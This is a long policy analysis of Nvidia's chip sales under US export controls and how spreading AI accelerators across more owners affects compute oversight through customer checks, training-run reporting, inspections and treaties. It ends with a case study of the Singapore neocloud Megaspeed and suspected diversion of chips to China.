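It is easy to find evidence that buyers in China get chips despite the export rules. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country. At 1,472 watts per GPU, the figure for CoreWeave's older fleet, that would be about a million GPUs. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. It would be awkward for Nvidia to cite this evidence, because the company dismisses some reports of diversion as unsubstantiated and untrue.

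Despite the smuggling, China seems to have received far fewer chips than it would have bought without export controls. Together with Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 official sales, the smuggled chips would bring China's total to between 0.7 million and 2 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's 781,000 were between 4 and 5 percent of all the Nvidia compute sold since 2022, so the world total was around 17 million and China's share was between 4 and 12 percent. Before the rules tightened in October 2023, China and the other countries they affected had brought in 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. The comparison is rough because it mixes revenue with computing power and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

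Buyers might also turn to another vendor. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. CoreWeave alone had more than twice as many GPUs by December. Huawei has probably increased its output since, but a cloud company in Brazil or Saudi Arabia can hardly count on it for a large order while it cannot meet demand in China. AMD and Google are more realistic alternatives, but both must follow the same American rules.

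Nvidia also argues in its filing that its exclusion from China has helped Chinese competitors build larger groups of developers and customers, which they can later use to challenge it elsewhere. These groups bring in more than revenue. Engineers who write software for Huawei's chips find and fix faults, which improves the product for later customers. In the bargaining model, a good Chinese chip on the world market would give every foreign buyer a better alternative to Nvidia.

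The best reply is that Beijing would have supported these rivals anyway. China has subsidized its chip industry since long before the American controls of 2022, and it has restricted purchases of Nvidia's products even when Washington allowed them. Huawei's sales have been limited more by what Chinese factories can make than by a lack of customers. Extra demand does little for a company that already sells everything it can produce, at least until it can build more capacity. Over ten years, though, assured demand helps to pay for that capacity, so Nvidia is probably right that controls strengthen its rivals in the long run. Washington has to decide whether delaying Chinese AI in the meantime is worth strengthening those rivals.

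The claim that American chips abroad serve American interests has official support. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's statement on the November rule, commits the government to promoting the worldwide use of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Foreign sales pay for research and keep buyers dependent on American suppliers. Kress said in August 2025 that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy. In April 2026, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

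Dependence on American chips gives the American government influence only if it is sometimes willing to refuse a sale. Selling to everyone would give up the influence that is supposed to justify the sales. Even a refusal would take time to have an effect, because chips already delivered keep running. The world could also use American chips by renting them from Microsoft, and the American government has more influence over Microsoft than over a foreign cloud company.

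Nvidia's interests and Washington's differ most clearly over Chinese AI models. Nvidia warns investors about any rule that would limit its support for applications built on models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, because people who run those models need accelerators. A Chinese model that wins users worldwide is a commercial success for Nvidia but a setback for U.S. officials who want American developers to stay ahead.

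### China as a test

China offers a way to check these claims, because Washington and Beijing have both changed their policies several times since 2025.

| Period | American policy | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | License needed for the H20 | $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and orders |
| From August 2025 | Some H20 licenses | About $50 million of sales by November 2025 |
| February to July 2026 | Licenses for small numbers of H200s | $0.4 billion charge; under 1% of data center revenue in the quarter to July |
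| August to October 2026 | H200 licensing continues | $2.4 billion of sales, about 2% of data center revenue |
| November 2026 | New rule on remote access | Nvidia stops shipping and leaves China out of its forecast |

The $50 million figure comes from Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's accounts. When the United States allowed the H20 again, Chinese customers bought almost none because their own government discouraged or blocked the purchases. The same thing happened with the H200 at first. This counts against the idea that Chinese buyers turn to Huawei because of American refusals. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in a single quarter, so Beijing did not block every purchase, and some Chinese companies evidently still wanted Nvidia's chips.

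The license terms were also poor for Nvidia. The license required inspection in the United States, and importing the chips for it triggered a 25 percent tariff that Nvidia could not pass on to its customers. On a product that sells for $100 and has $25 worth of parts, a tariff on the full price would cut Nvidia's profit from $75 to $50. During a shortage, Nvidia should prefer to sell to anyone else, if the same parts can go into products other customers want. Nvidia must therefore have been interested in China mainly for future sales.

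Huang estimated in August 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia. That would have added about a quarter to its data center revenue for fiscal 2026, more than Microsoft's estimated share. The estimate is probably too high, since Huang was arguing for access to that market when he gave it.

Kress announced the halt on November 17, five days after Huang resigned and amid scrutiny of suspected illegal chip transfers. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export compliance (Betz, *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance*, 2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The board reinstated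 Huang as chief executive on November 23, according to Xinhua, so Nvidia may resume the campaign for China.

Losing sales to China did little visible damage to Nvidia. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 without any data center chip sales to China, compared with $115.8 billion in the previous quarter. Adjusted for the new quarter having fourteen weeks instead of thirteen, the forecast is about $121 billion, still 6 percent more than the previous quarter's revenue excluding China. On the same call, Kress said that Nvidia's investments in neoclouds and guarantees for them would continue along existing lines, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia did not announce a new effort to find replacement customers, and it did not need to during a shortage.

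The closure of October 2023 was different, because China was then one of Nvidia's largest markets. Huang gave his Dubai speech on national AI within four months of it. The loss of China may explain the push for sovereign buyers just as well as fear of the hyperscalers does. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because losing up to a quarter of its market would also have made Nvidia more dependent on its remaining customers.

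### Selling more or depending less

A company would oppose most export controls whether it only wanted to sell more chips or wanted to depend less on a few large customers. Nvidia's lobbying against controls is therefore weak evidence of which motive is stronger. The details of what it opposes are more informative.

Selling to China is a doubtful way for Nvidia to reduce its dependence on hyperscalers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have plenty of money, and their demand does not come from Microsoft. But they can buy chips that Microsoft has refused only if the US and Chinese governments both agree, and either could change its mind before delivery. These customers are therefore worth much less as a fallback in a negotiation than their size suggests. Nvidia's long campaign for access to China looks more like an effort to protect future sales and keep developers away from Huawei.

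Nvidia's opposition to the GAIN AI Act is harder to explain as a wish for more short-term sales. American buyers would have taken the chips that Nvidia could not send to China, and those sales would have carried no tariff. Nvidia would have sold about as many chips but had less freedom to choose who got them, which suggests that it cared who its customers were. However, the customers it wanted to keep were Chinese, and its reason could again have been concern about Huawei rather than Microsoft.

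The exemption for American companies in the November 2026 rule offers a cleaner test of whether Nvidia wants a wider range of buyers or only more sales. If Microsoft and CoreWeave build in Malaysia what local companies cannot, Nvidia may sell the same number of chips there, but to fewer independent buyers. If Nvidia cared only about volume, it would concentrate on getting licenses approved quickly, but if it wanted other buyers, it would press BIS to treat regional clouds like American ones, even if total sales stayed the same. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. A request for equal treatment would fit the account of Nvidia as a supplier trying to depend less on its largest customers, though Nvidia could also do that under the exemption by selling more to CoreWeave, SpaceX and other American companies outside the usual five.

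## What more chip owners mean for each oversight tool

Each new buyer Nvidia finds may be another company that an overseer has to watch. An example with invented shares shows how quickly the number of companies can grow.

Suppose five large companies each own 16 percent of the world's accelerators and twenty small ones each own 1 percent. To cover 90 percent of the chips, an overseer must watch the five large companies and ten of the small ones, or 15 in all. If the large companies instead own 10 percent each and fifty small ones own 1 percent each, the overseer must watch the five large companies and forty of the small ones, or 45 in all. The number of companies to watch triples when the large owners' combined share falls from 80 to 50 percent.

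Covering 90 percent of the chips is little use against someone who wants to avoid notice, because ten small owners remain unwatched in both cases. It matters more whether any of those ten could train a leading model. An H100 that runs at 40 percent of its top speed for 90 days performs about

0.4 × (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × (7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, would therefore take about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. A run ten times as large would take 325,000. If the world had 20 million H100s, each small owner in the example would have 200,000.

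| | Five owners at 16%, twenty at 1% | Five owners at 10%, fifty at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | 25 | 55 |
| Owners to watch to cover 90% of chips | 15 | 45 |
| Owners able to run 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days | 25 | 55 |
| Owners able to run 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days | 5 | 5 |

In both cases, an overseer concerned only with the larger run must watch the same five companies. Overseeing the smaller run means watching every owner, since even one with 1 percent of the chips could finish it in about two weeks. In reality, Epoch AI estimates that at least seven companies outside China had more than 325,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025: the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI.

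The table assumes that each owner can use all its chips for one job, although most owners spread them over several sites and rent many of them out. It also leaves out partnerships. Two small owners, or a customer renting from both, would have enough chips for the larger run if they could split it across distant sites. The last row depends on the size of the world's stock. If the stock doubled and the shares stayed the same, an owner with 1 percent would have 400,000 H100s, and the number of companies able to do the larger run would rise from five to 25 or 55.

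### Customer checks

A cloud company already collects much of what a customer check needs. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud companies record chip-hours, types of accelerator, network layout, power draw and data traffic for purposes such as billing and fraud detection. A customer check would add the customer's identity, real owners, key staff and stated purpose. Under a scheme Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023, the company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

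Large training runs are hard to miss in such records. At the speed assumed above, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, Epoch AI's figure for renting an H100 in 2025, that would cost about $140 million. A small cloud company would notice a customer spending that much even sooner than Microsoft would.

A small neocloud might be less willing than Microsoft to turn a customer away. If its yearly revenue were $300 million, refusing a $140 million contract would mean giving up a sum equal to nearly half that revenue, perhaps while a loan was coming due. Microsoft could refuse the same contract with little effect on its finances. The smaller company also has fewer lawyers and investigators to find out who owns a customer that hides behind a chain of subsidiaries.

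More operators also give a barred customer more places to try. Suppose each operator has a 2 percent chance of accepting such a customer by mistake, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* operators accepts the customer is then 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 10 percent with five operators, 40 percent with 25 and 67 percent with 55. Operators could lower these chances by warning each other. But Ansari considers coordination between providers the hard part of customer checks, and notes that a customer refused by one company can divide its work among several others.

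Under the American rule of November 2026 on remote access, the number of operators can affect how many chips Chinese customers can use without a license. The limit of about 760 H100s applies to each data center or group of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a whole. A hyperscaler's sites may often be linked in this way, but those of unrelated neoclouds usually would not be. If each operator in the example had one site and stayed just below the limit, 25 operators could supply about 19,000 H100s without a license, and 55 could supply about 42,000. Chips spread over that many sites would suit experiments and inference much better than one large training run.

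The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. This shift makes the government rely more on operators' compliance work, just as Nvidia is adding operators with less experience of it.

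A foreign state that runs its own cloud may know who the customer is and still see no reason to refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions, stricter licensing and bans on exports to the companies involved. These threats give a government a reason to police its own operators, but to carry them out, the United States would have to risk a dispute with a country such as Malaysia or Brazil over what one company there had rented out.

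A new operator doesn't always add another company responsible for checking customers. When Microsoft rents a neocloud's capacity and resells it, Microsoft still deals with the final customers and can check them. The neocloud may see only that Microsoft is using the chips. Customer checks weaken most when a neocloud finds many customers of its own, as Nvidia would like it to.

A few large clouds would struggle to apply these checks to inference even if they owned every chip, and the spread of small operators makes the problem worse. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the large, identifiable customers behind long training jobs with the huge number of small, often automated requests that make up inference. It also reports an argument that capable open models have made chokepoints in computing power partly obsolete, because people can use them without going through a handful of clouds.

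Privacy law is another obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that customer checks conflict with some privacy rules. The paper also questions whether cloud companies could monitor customers' activity on the necessary scale, legally or commercially. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a less demanding measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Such reports would probably come mainly from companies with large compliance departments and little to lose from offending one customer.

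### Reports of large training runs

Dispersion has less effect on reporting rules, because most of them now apply to the company that develops the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The threshold in California's law is 10<sup>26</sup>, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws bind only developers, while an earlier, failed California bill would also have covered companies that supply computing power. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. If OpenAI moved a training run from Microsoft to CoreWeave, its duties under these laws would not change.

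The federal position is less clear. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models and that it was uncertain which models the framework covered.

Spreading chips among more owners makes it harder to check whether a developer's report is true. Ansari finds that the European, American and British approaches all rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Biden's order partly addressed this by also requiring cloud companies with very large clusters to report, so a regulator could have compared a developer's account with its cloud supplier's.

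That comparison is simple when one cloud hosts the whole run. But a developer might divide a run of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations among three operators, which supply 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The run is over the threshold, but no operator handles more than half of the run. The regulator has to know which three sets of records to add together. This can happen even if the developer isn't hiding anything, since it may do the main training in one place and later stages wherever it can find chips.

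Software can recognize AI training from its power use and network traffic, but it is less accurate when a developer spreads the training over several providers. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified training correctly 95 percent of the time, across ten kinds of model, when the cloud company cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise their work.

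A neocloud's records may, however, be more independent evidence than a hyperscaler's. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers, so any records it supplied would come from the same company whose claims they were meant to check. A neocloud that rents chips to OpenAI is at least a separate company. It may not want to contradict the customer that provides most of its income, but a legal duty to keep and hand over records would leave it less choice.

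In a national project, one state-backed company may own the chips, run the data center and develop the model, as Humain intends to do. This can leave no outside party to observe the work. The European rules apply to models that developers offer in the European Union, and California reserves some duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A new national developer that trained a model for its own country's ministries could fall outside both the European rules and those California duties.

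### On-site inspection

Inspectors can test claims that a regulator would otherwise have to accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count chips by their unique identifiers and compare a site's power use with what the declared chips should need. For example, 10,000 H100s would draw 14.7 megawatts at 1,472 watts each, the figure for CoreWeave's older fleet. If the meter showed 17 megawatts, the extra 2.3 could supply about 1,500 undeclared chips.

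The calculation works best at a site that runs one type of chip near full load all the time, as a large training cluster often does. A neocloud with hundreds of customers may have several generations of chips and a load that changes by the hour. If its declared chips were only 80 percent busy, undeclared chips could run without raising the meter reading above the expected maximum. Inspectors would then have to rely more on counting chips.

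Other checks depend on the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests examining a data center's design for hidden rooms, a method it borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also says that security cameras are already standard in data centers, and that suppliers of other equipment may have records that expose an undeclared site. If a neocloud leases only part of a building, the plans, camera footage and electricity records may belong to the landlord, so an inspector would need both companies to cooperate.

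The inspectors' workload depends on the number of sites more than the number of owners. If inspectors went to each building twice a year, a million H100s would need 20 visits a year in ten buildings and 2,000 in a thousand. But ten neoclouds may rent halls on a single campus, while one hyperscaler may have chips in a hundred places. More buyers therefore increase the workload only to the extent that they put their chips in separate buildings. More owners do always mean more agreements about access, confidentiality and who pays for the interruption.

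American officials also need the host government's permission to inspect a data center abroad, whether in Riyadh or Munich. The United States can make access a condition of the sale only if the chips need an export license. A government that built a data center to depend less on other countries may see foreign inspection as a form of that dependence. It might accept inspectors from an international body more readily than Americans.

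### Agreements that count chips

A treaty limiting AI training would have to account for every group of chips above some size, so it would need cooperation from governments as well as operators. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and divides governments' work into three tasks: following new chips from the factory to approved data centers, stopping those data centers from breaking the rules, and finding undeclared chips.

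The number of owners hardly affects the start of the first task, because nearly all the chips still come from TSMC and contain memory from three companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the monitoring of approved sites to keep working too, since it treats each chip individually, but they expect it to cost more as more actors become able to break the agreement. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

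Satellite detection fails for small sites because they look like ordinary buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. This is a single small test, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

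Electricity records are of limited use for finding AI data centers. A power company can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, some of which use far more than 10 megawatts.

Whether this matters depends on what size of cluster a treaty covers. The table uses limits from three proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare: Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed.

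| Proposal and rule | Limit | About how many H100s | How visible such a site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, ban | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | 100,000 | Difficult to hide |
| Miotti, ban | 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second | 10,000 | Mostly visible unless someone hides it |
| Aguirre, license | 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second | 1,000 | Resembles other commercial buildings |
| Miotti, license | 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second | 100 | Fits in a container |
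| *An International Agreement*, monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 | Fits in a server rack or two |

At the top of the table, spreading chips among more owners does little harm to oversight, because a new owner with a large enough cluster would be hard to overlook. At the bottom, a treaty would cover universities, hospitals and small companies. Inspectors could not find them all from outside, so they would have to rely on sales records and on owners coming forward.

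Those records are already thinner for small owners. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate from Epoch AI's data that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to a specific company. Of the rest, 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these but might leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is an upper limit on how many chips someone could have hidden, and most of them are probably in ordinary use. When Nvidia sells chips to a small foreign cloud instead of Microsoft, their ownership is likely to be less well documented.

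Better sales records would help with this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) repeats a recommendation that chip makers and sellers report every transfer. The November rule creates a small version of such a system. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption for American companies in countries such as Malaysia depends on monthly reports. These reports will give BIS a regular record of American companies' chips there. It will learn about local companies from their license applications and any conditions it attaches to the licenses.

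New sovereign buyers also change which governments would have to sign a treaty on AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts about half of the world's data center capacity in the United States and much of the rest in China, counting ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. If AI chips are distributed similarly, a treaty between those two governments would cover most of them. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region host over 90 percent of the AI computing power that leading companies are projected to have. But those regions contain dozens of governments, and the figure leaves out national companies such as Humain.

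A national project with 600,000 chips would affect a treaty aimed at the largest clusters, because its government could stay outside the treaty and host developers who wanted to avoid it. A project with a few thousand chips would make little difference. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. This would work more slowly on a country that already has enough chips for several years than on one that needs regular supplies.

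*An International Agreement* would go further. Its inspectors would verify what chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chip whose use the inspectors could not verify. It would also gather chips into monitored buildings. A small cloud company could keep its chips and customers but would have to move the hardware. Many companies could still own chips, as long as they kept them in few places.

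### The case that dispersion does little harm

A large site is equally visible whoever owns it. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the sites that house about 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips, although it was looking only for very large sites. A neocloud that built a 500-megawatt campus would attract as much attention from local newspapers and power companies as Microsoft would. Few of Nvidia's new buyers can attempt the largest training runs as long as those runs need hundreds of thousands of chips.

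Many neoclouds also serve the same few customers. *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe* cites Ed Zitron's calculation that CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda would have $1 billion in combined revenue without Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. CoreWeave's revenue alone was over $5 billion, so those five companies must have provided more than four-fifths of the three neoclouds' revenue. An overseer with good access to OpenAI and the hyperscalers would already know about most of the work on these neoclouds' chips, regardless of what the neoclouds reported.

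This is good evidence that dispersion has done little harm so far, but it is less reassuring about the future. The more Nvidia succeeds in building up buyers that do not depend on the hyperscalers, the less an overseer will learn from the hyperscalers and their largest tenants.

The need for huge clusters may not last either. If better methods cut the computation for the 325,000-chip run to a third, the run would need about 108,000 chips, and all the small owners in the example could do it. Developers are also learning to train across separate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect both trends to push the relevant cluster size down toward the range that is hard to detect. A spread of chips that looks harmless today could matter a good deal in a few years, when the chips would still be running.

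Finally, although large, visible sites make chips easier to find, the rest of oversight depends on cooperation as much as before. Satellite images can show that a new campus has opened in the Gulf, but only the operator, its tenant or an inspector can say whether the chips there are training a model or answering customers' questions.

### The case for some dispersion

If a few companies hold nearly all the chips, they can decide who gets to develop AI. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, and Amazon supplies developers and invests in them, so each has a reason to treat some customers better than others. A researcher or start-up that one cloud company turns away needs another source of computing power.

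Suppose each operator independently refuses a legitimate customer half the time. With five operators, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 percent. With 25, it is practically zero. In the earlier example, a barred customer had a 40 percent chance of finding an operator that would accept it by mistake when there were 25 operators, and a 67 percent chance when there were 55. In this simple model, legitimate customers get most of the benefit from the first few operators, while each additional operator continues to raise a barred customer's chance of being accepted.

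In practice, chip owners' refusals to serve a customer are not independent, because five American hyperscalers and fifty American neoclouds would all have to obey the same order from Washington. Adding more American owners protects a customer from a company's commercial interests but not from the American government. Only an operator under another government can do that, and it protects the customer fully only while it can still get chips. Sovereign buyers are therefore more valuable than American neoclouds to anyone who fears that one country will control access to AI. Their independence from Washington also makes them the hardest owners for the United States to oversee.

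Any power that lets a government stop a dangerous training run would also let it cut off a university, a newspaper or a foreign rival it disliked. If fewer operators ran the chips, the government would need to persuade or threaten fewer people to do this. Rules and courts can limit such abuse at home, but they may do little to protect foreign customers.

Wider ownership can also give other governments something to oversee. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of GPUs in public clouds that divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough to develop AI, a "Compute South" where countries can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with almost nothing. India can require Yotta to identify its customers or report a training run, but it can't require this of a data center in Virginia. When chips move to India,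 some oversight power shifts from the American government to the Indian government. Total oversight then depends on whether India uses its new powers and whether the two governments share what they learn.

Competition policy and customer checks conflict because a competitive market is supposed to let a customer refused by one company find another, which customer checks are supposed to prevent. Asad Ramzanali's essay *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* argues that cloud computing has become critical infrastructure. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology, agrees but emphasizes the lack of government oversight of cloud work that affects national security.

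The easiest way to exclude some customers while letting the rest choose freely among many cloud companies is for a government to decide whom to exclude and require every company to follow the same list. But the smallest companies would then have to check customers as carefully as the largest, and the government that kept the list would have the control over access that some countries are buying chips to avoid.

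## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a neocloud based in Singapore, grew from almost nothing into Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia in about two years. In November 2026 the American government confirmed a criminal investigation of the company and put it on a trade blacklist. Prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed, and no authority has publicly found that its chips went to China. However, official statements and company filings give dates for most of the checks on Megaspeed, from Nvidia's approval to the blacklisting.

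### How Megaspeed became a large customer

Megaspeed dates from 2015 and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), which cites Reuters' reading of the company's filings. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes it as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation, apparently dating its creation to 2023. Megaspeed calls itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner on its website.

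Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. It spent less than $1 million in cash on investing activities in 2024, so suppliers or customers probably financed most of the new assets. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, may have been one of them. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that company records reviewed by Reuters include $3.6 billion of deposits from an Alibaba unit.

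Nvidia's leadership knew Megaspeed. In June 2024, Jensen Huang met several major Asian customers at a bar in Taipei, where he stood next to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. Megaspeed bought $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year, according to ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a reprint of the Times article.

Customs records give the best figure for Megaspeed's purchases. Thairath Online, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the company imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, into Malaysia and Indonesia between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were from the Blackwell generation. The records Reuters reviewed show $13.3 billion of deals for Nvidia hardware, but a deal is weaker evidence than an import, because a buyer can cancel an order or resell the same machines within its own group.

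Even Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia accounted for a small share of its sales. Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscalers came to about $105 billion between February 2024 and October 2025. Imports of $4.6 billion would be a little over 4 percent of that, and less after subtracting what server makers add to the price.

### The investigation

The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips and opened an investigation in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials checked the company on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department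 later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Accounts differ on why Commerce stepped back. The New York Times reported that the department halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and told them that a senior Commerce official had agreed to it. According to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), Commerce officials replied that the official had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more routine reason in its title. The joint statement presents the transfer as a normal step after the on-site check and does not mention a pause.

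An American senator asked the Commerce Department to look into Megaspeed, and Singapore's police then announced an investigation in October 2025.

The two departments issued their statement on November 16. A week later, Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Selling them goods covered by American export rules now requires a license, which BIS will normally refuse.

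### What nobody has proved

BIS listed the companies because it saw a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that diversion had taken place. The joint statement likewise refers only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

Bloomberg found in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported far more hardware than seemed to be in use, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. This gap is much of the public evidence for diversion, but it could also come from chips waiting for a building or electricity, or from data centers that the reporters missed. Yotta's long delays in India show that a neocloud can fall well behind its plans without anyone suspecting it of smuggling.

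In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center with links to Alice Huang. If the report is correct, it shows that restricted chips reached China, but not that they passed through Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* repeats a larger allegation, that 240,000 restricted chips went to China. No authority has confirmed that number, which is well above the 136,000 chips in the Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and would therefore require large shipments by other routes.

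Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba at many of its sites. This was legal before the November rule on remote access, so Alibaba's use of a whole data center is not evidence of a crime before then.

Megaspeed told the press that its business was lawful and that Alice Huang had left in August 2025. AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) adds that the company hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance with export rules. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, but a vendor can drop a customer under investigation without having found anything itself. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex is one of the seven listed companies, said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

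Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so clearing someone of an offense there would not settle whether anyone broke American export law. Its police can act on fraud or false declarations under local law. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

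News organizations have also reported that American officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Beijing denies them. Even if they were true, they would not show where Megaspeed's chips went.

### Whether Nvidia went looking for this buyer

Nvidia approved Megaspeed in four days and treated it as an important regional customer. This is consistent with a vendor building up new buyers, but also with a low bar for partners in general. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how long Nvidia took to approve other new cloud companies in 2023. If four days was normal, the approval time is better evidence about how Nvidia checked its partners than about Megaspeed in particular.

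The supply route makes an ordinary commercial explanation more likely. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, most of them from the American branch of a Chinese company, according to the Times. Stanciuc reports an order for $804 million of GB300 hardware from a supplier with links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Megaspeed was thus largely an indirect customer of Nvidia, and a server maker would probably have filled its orders whether or not Nvidia was worried about Microsoft.

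Nvidia had reasons to value Megaspeed beyond the number of chips it bought. Chips were scarce for much of this period, so Nvidia could have sold many of the same ones elsewhere. But Megaspeed brought Nvidia demand from Alibaba, which Nvidia could no longer supply freely inside China after October 2023. That demand kept Chinese developers working with Nvidia's products and didn't depend on the American hyperscalers.

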